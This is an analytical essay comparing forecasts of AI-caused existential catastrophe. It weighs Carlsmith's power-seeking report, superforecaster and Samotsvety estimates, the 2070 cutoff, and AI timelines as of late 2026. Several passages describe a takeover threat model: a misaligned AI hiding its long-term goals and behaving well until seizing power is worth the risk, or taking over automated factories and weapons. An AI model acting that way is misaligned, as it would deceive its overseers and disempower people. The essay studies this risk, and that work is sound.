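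His doubt about long-term questions is stronger. Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events that shows how often something happens. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, argues that this works even for apparently unique events such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* replies that such events are far less unusual than human extinction caused by AI. People have compared AI extinction to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, but neither is a close match. If the essay is right, skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to this question. But the same objection applies to Carlsmith's own probabilities, so it is a reason to trust both sides less and doesn't particularly support his higher number.

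Carlsmith counted the superforecasters' estimates as outside evidence against his view, along with financial markets and academic economists not seeming to expect explosive growth from AI. He also cited a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave low estimates after discussing the arguments. A participant in that tournament replied that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their subgroup. That complaint doesn't apply to Good Judgment's project, whose first 21 forecasters each reviewed Carlsmith's report.

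### Their record on AI progress

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2070, but the same tournament shows how superforecasters did on shorter-term questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts in relevant fields, who made their forecasts between June and October 2022, about when Good Judgment's first reviewers were at work. Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

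On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what in fact happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
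| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054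 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These errors most directly affect the estimates for timelines and incentives, where Good Judgment's forecasters were already more confident than Carlsmith. Raising both of those medians to 100% would increase the product of the medians for all the premises only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Faster progress matters more if it also changes the probabilities of the later premises. A society has a much better chance of responding if it has ten years, rather than one, between the first serious AI failures and systems able to take over. Any superforecaster who gave disempowerment 5% while expecting slow progress should now give it more. The benchmark results can't show how much more, because they don't measure how well people contain AI.

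The mistakes on AI might also reflect a general habit of expecting slow change, which has often served forecasters well. In the 2022 tournament, neither superforecasters nor experts individually did better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters expected less and were closer. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment yet, despite their mistakes about what it would be able to do.

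Accuracy in the tournament was also little help in deciding whose view of the long-term risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

People who predicted AI progress well have a similar gap in their record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to AI agents, but its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly did not. Kokotajlo put the probability of disempowerment at 95%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%. That probability depends heavily on how governments, companies and the public would react to a disaster, and a good record on AI capabilities is only weak evidence that someone can predict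 those reactions.

### The Samotsvety forecasters

Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, studied Carlsmith's report and gave much higher estimates. Lifland, one of the twelve reviewers, started the group with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. Its members discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings, although those short of time may only have skimmed it or watched Carlsmith's presentation. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. Good Judgment's final medians imply about 0.5% for the same event.

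In 2022 Lifland surveyed eleven members and published the results. Together they gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happens before APS systems exist. Individual answers ran from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The group also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. That question covered every way AI might cause a catastrophe, including misuse, and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Neither figure is directly comparable with the superforecasters' 1%.

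Part of the difference probably comes from who joined. Samotsvety recruited mostly on forecasting records but added some members through social connections. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. He therefore calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. They gave 14% for a takeover by 2100, compared with 25% for the full group, and 23% for a catastrophe given artificial general intelligence, compared with 38%. These lower figures may still be influenced by the group's general view, because several forecasters had become more involved in the movement since joining.

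Lifland gives Samotsvety's estimates more weight than a superforecaster average, though he admits to bias. He points out that Samotsvety's three founders took three of the top four places on INFER, a forecasting platform where some superforecasters also competed. He also cites two superforecaster predictions, neither about AI, that he thought were wrong at the time. The superforecasters gave an 84% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine, while he gave 55%, and they underestimated the Delta wave of the coronavirus. A forum commenter replied that such misses are easy to find for any group, and that a fair comparison would need questions chosen in advance.

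## What the 2070 cutoff says about when the risk falls

Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true, not because he expected the danger to be over by then. His main arguments don't depend on APS systems arriving by any particular time. He notes that his estimates would be higher with a later date, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist.

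The 5% covers about fifty years and isn't broken down by year or decade. One person might expect 4 percentage points in the 2030s and 1 point over the rest of the period, while another expects 4 points in the 2060s. Both would report 5% by 2070, but they would disagree about how soon safeguards have to be ready. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, at about a tenth of a point a year, because there is almost no risk of this kind until APS systems exist.

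### Separating arrival from danger

The total depends on both when APS systems arrive and how dangerous they are. Dividing it by the probability of the timelines premise removes most of the effect of dates and gives Carlsmith's 7.9% risk given APS systems. If such systems were certain to arrive eventually, and equally dangerous whenever they came, the risk over all time would be 7.9%, with about 2.8 percentage points of it after 2070.

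However, a lasting ban, a technical obstacle or some other catastrophe could prevent APS systems from ever arriving. If the chance that they ever arrive is 85%, the risk over all time falls to 6.7%, and only 1.6 percentage points of that come after 2070.

APS systems could also be more or less dangerous if they arrive later. Researchers would have longer to work on alignment, and Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. But he also thought much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time people build APS systems. A misaligned system could take over automated factories, laboratories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers. Defenders would also have better AI. Carlsmith gave no estimate for systems that arrive after 2070, so the 2.8 points are only an example calculation.

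There is also a delay between arrival and harm. Carlsmith's deadline applies to all six premises, so a system built in 2065 counts only if it disempowers humanity within five years. He thought a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, until open power-seeking was worth the risk of discovery. Suppose arrival is equally likely in every year from 2030 to 2070, and any takeover happens ten years after arrival. Takeovers by systems that arrive after 2060 would then miss the deadline. The 7.9% would cover only three quarters of the risk from systems that arrive by 2070, and the full figure would be about 10.5%.

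Dividing by the timelines premise also changes how the reviewers compare:

| | APS systems by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Risk given APS systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Superforecasters, final | 80% | 1% | 1.3% |

Wallace's 17% is the product of his answers to the later premises. It counts every disempowerment as a catastrophe because he gave no number for that step. (Dividing his rounded total by 10% would give 20%.) His total is well below Carlsmith's, but he thought APS systems would be about twice as dangerous if they came. Nearly all of the gap between his 2% and Levinstein's 12% comes from when they expected APS systems to arrive. Aschenbrenner also expected them to arrive late, but his estimate of the risk given APS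 systems is still only about a quarter of Carlsmith's. Arrival dates explain almost none of the difference between the superforecasters' low total and Carlsmith's.

### Forecasts that give several dates

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. Their final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They put 20 percentage points of probability in the 30 years after Carlsmith's cutoff, compared with 28 in the 27 years before it. The Samotsvety forecasters, whom Lifland surveyed in 2022, expected AGI sooner, with 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100.

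The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the 80% they gave for APS systems by the same year. Both forecasts can be reasonable because an APS system may be poor at most jobs. Carlsmith's premise also requires only that building an APS system become possible and affordable, whereas the AGI question requires that AGI exist.

Definitions made an even larger difference in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly as that would.

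Good Judgment's forecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying that by the 40% chance they gave to AGI by 2070 yields 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's whole argument. The extra 130 years could account for much of the difference. But the AGI question also covers catastrophes that don't require all of Carlsmith's premises, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the 2.4% falls after 2070.

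The tournament asked directly about harm by three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
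| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Subtracting each estimate from the next shows roughly how the risk is spread over time. The superforecasters' estimates imply a nearly level risk that more than a tenth of humanity dies, at 0.036 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.028 a year after that. The experts' estimates of the same risk fall from 0.23 to 0.14 points a year. The superforecasters' annual risk of near-total extinction rises almost fivefold after 2050.

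If the risk after 2050 is spread evenly, a 2070 cutoff would leave out about 39% of the superforecasters' estimated risk of mass death this century, 35% of the experts', and 55% of the superforecasters' estimated extinction risk. These percentages are based only on differences between medians. The events also differ from Carlsmith's, since AI could disempower people without killing them, so the table is more useful for the timing of the risk than for its size.

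The survey after the tournament suggests how long people expected the danger to last once AGI existed. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters gave human extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave it 6% and 7%. Two thirds of the superforecasters' risk therefore came after 2100, compared with one seventh of the experts'. The question did not specify that AI had to be the cause, so some of the later risk may come from other causes.

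Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

In a later Forecasting Research Institute project, sceptics and concerned participants nearly agreed on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, which the sceptics put at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

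The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Their forecasts for an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. The thousand-year forecasts are closer partly because they also counted large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. Even so, the sceptics were much less confident that AI would turn out well than their forecast for 2100 suggests. A 2070 cutoff leaves out most of what worried the sceptics and probably much less of what worried the concerned group.

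### The first two premises in December 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith thought existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Much of that has changed, though some of the three parts of the APS definition are easier to check than others.

AI now exceeds the best humans at some scientific research, having solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Carlsmith's condition for advanced capability is somewhat stricter, because the AI must be able to automate a task almost fully and the task must confer significant power. Proving theorems confers little power by itself, but research on AI confers more. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI has automated a good part of this work, but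 not all of it, because human researchers still contribute.

Agentic planning is the easiest part to establish. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if describing it as one predicts its behavior well enough, even if it has no goals until someone gives it a task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) cites METR's finding that in May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Work of that length usually involves choosing steps, checking results and changing course.

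There is more doubt about strategic awareness. Current language models can competently discuss what would follow from gaining computing power or resisting shutdown, but as Carlsmith pointed out about 2020 language models like GPT-3, a system must also use such knowledge in its own plans. An AI agent that helps with AI research presumably has to plan around limited computing power, but that falls short of planning to gain power over people. It is therefore debatable whether any system today meets the whole definition, but it would be surprising if developers could not build one that does by 2070.

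The premise about incentives also looks stronger than it did. Carlsmith had suggested that the lack of planning in the AI of 2021 might be a clue to which systems would matter economically. Companies now sell agents that plan, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than superforecasters expected. Developers also have an incentive to build agents because agents speed up their own research. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using revenue and the speed-up of software engineers to forecast when AI would automate coding. But not all of the two companies' revenue comes from agents, and specialised systems without strategic awareness could still do much of the work, as Carlsmith allowed.

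### How the reviewers moved their dates

Aschenbrenner had given APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070, but in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Kokotajlo's median was already 2030 when he reviewed the report. He and Lifland now publish forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group, mostly for milestones in automating AI development.

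One milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could not use both, would exist before 2029. After METR's November estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

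That last change relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. But even an error of twenty years would matter little for a cutoff in 2070.

Some people have also changed when they expect the danger itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on early versions of Carlsmith's report, thinks an AI takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

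A broader panel of experts expected slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AI that could outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this would happen, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which implies overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

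The panel's definition is much more demanding than Carlsmith's, and its forecasts of AI progress may already be too slow. Its experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours on METR's 80% measure, but the Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, though none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

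### What early arrival does to the estimate

If the probability of the first premise is now 95% and Carlsmith's other five answers stay the same, his total rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. On the earlier assumption that APS systems are certain to arrive eventually and equally dangerous whenever they come, the risk after 2070 would fall from 2.8 percentage points to 0.4. The estimate for 2070 would then be almost the same as the risk given APS systems.

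Wallace's total would rise far more, from 2% to about 16%, because late arrival was the main reason it was low. Aschenbrenner's would rise from 0.5% to 2%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to only 1.2%.

Early arrival also leaves more time for harm before 2070. An APS system that appears in 2030 has forty years to seek power, so a takeover ten years after its arrival would still come before the cutoff. The cutoff would still make a large difference to the estimate of someone who, like the median sceptic, expects humans to stay in charge for centuries after powerful AI arrives.

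The other premises might not stay the same, however. When Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40%, he allowed for the possibility of decades of research before APS systems arrived. If they arrive within a few years, researchers will have had much less time, and the risk given APS systems could be higher than 7.9%. But researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones Carlsmith had in mind, which gives them better evidence about how such systems behave.
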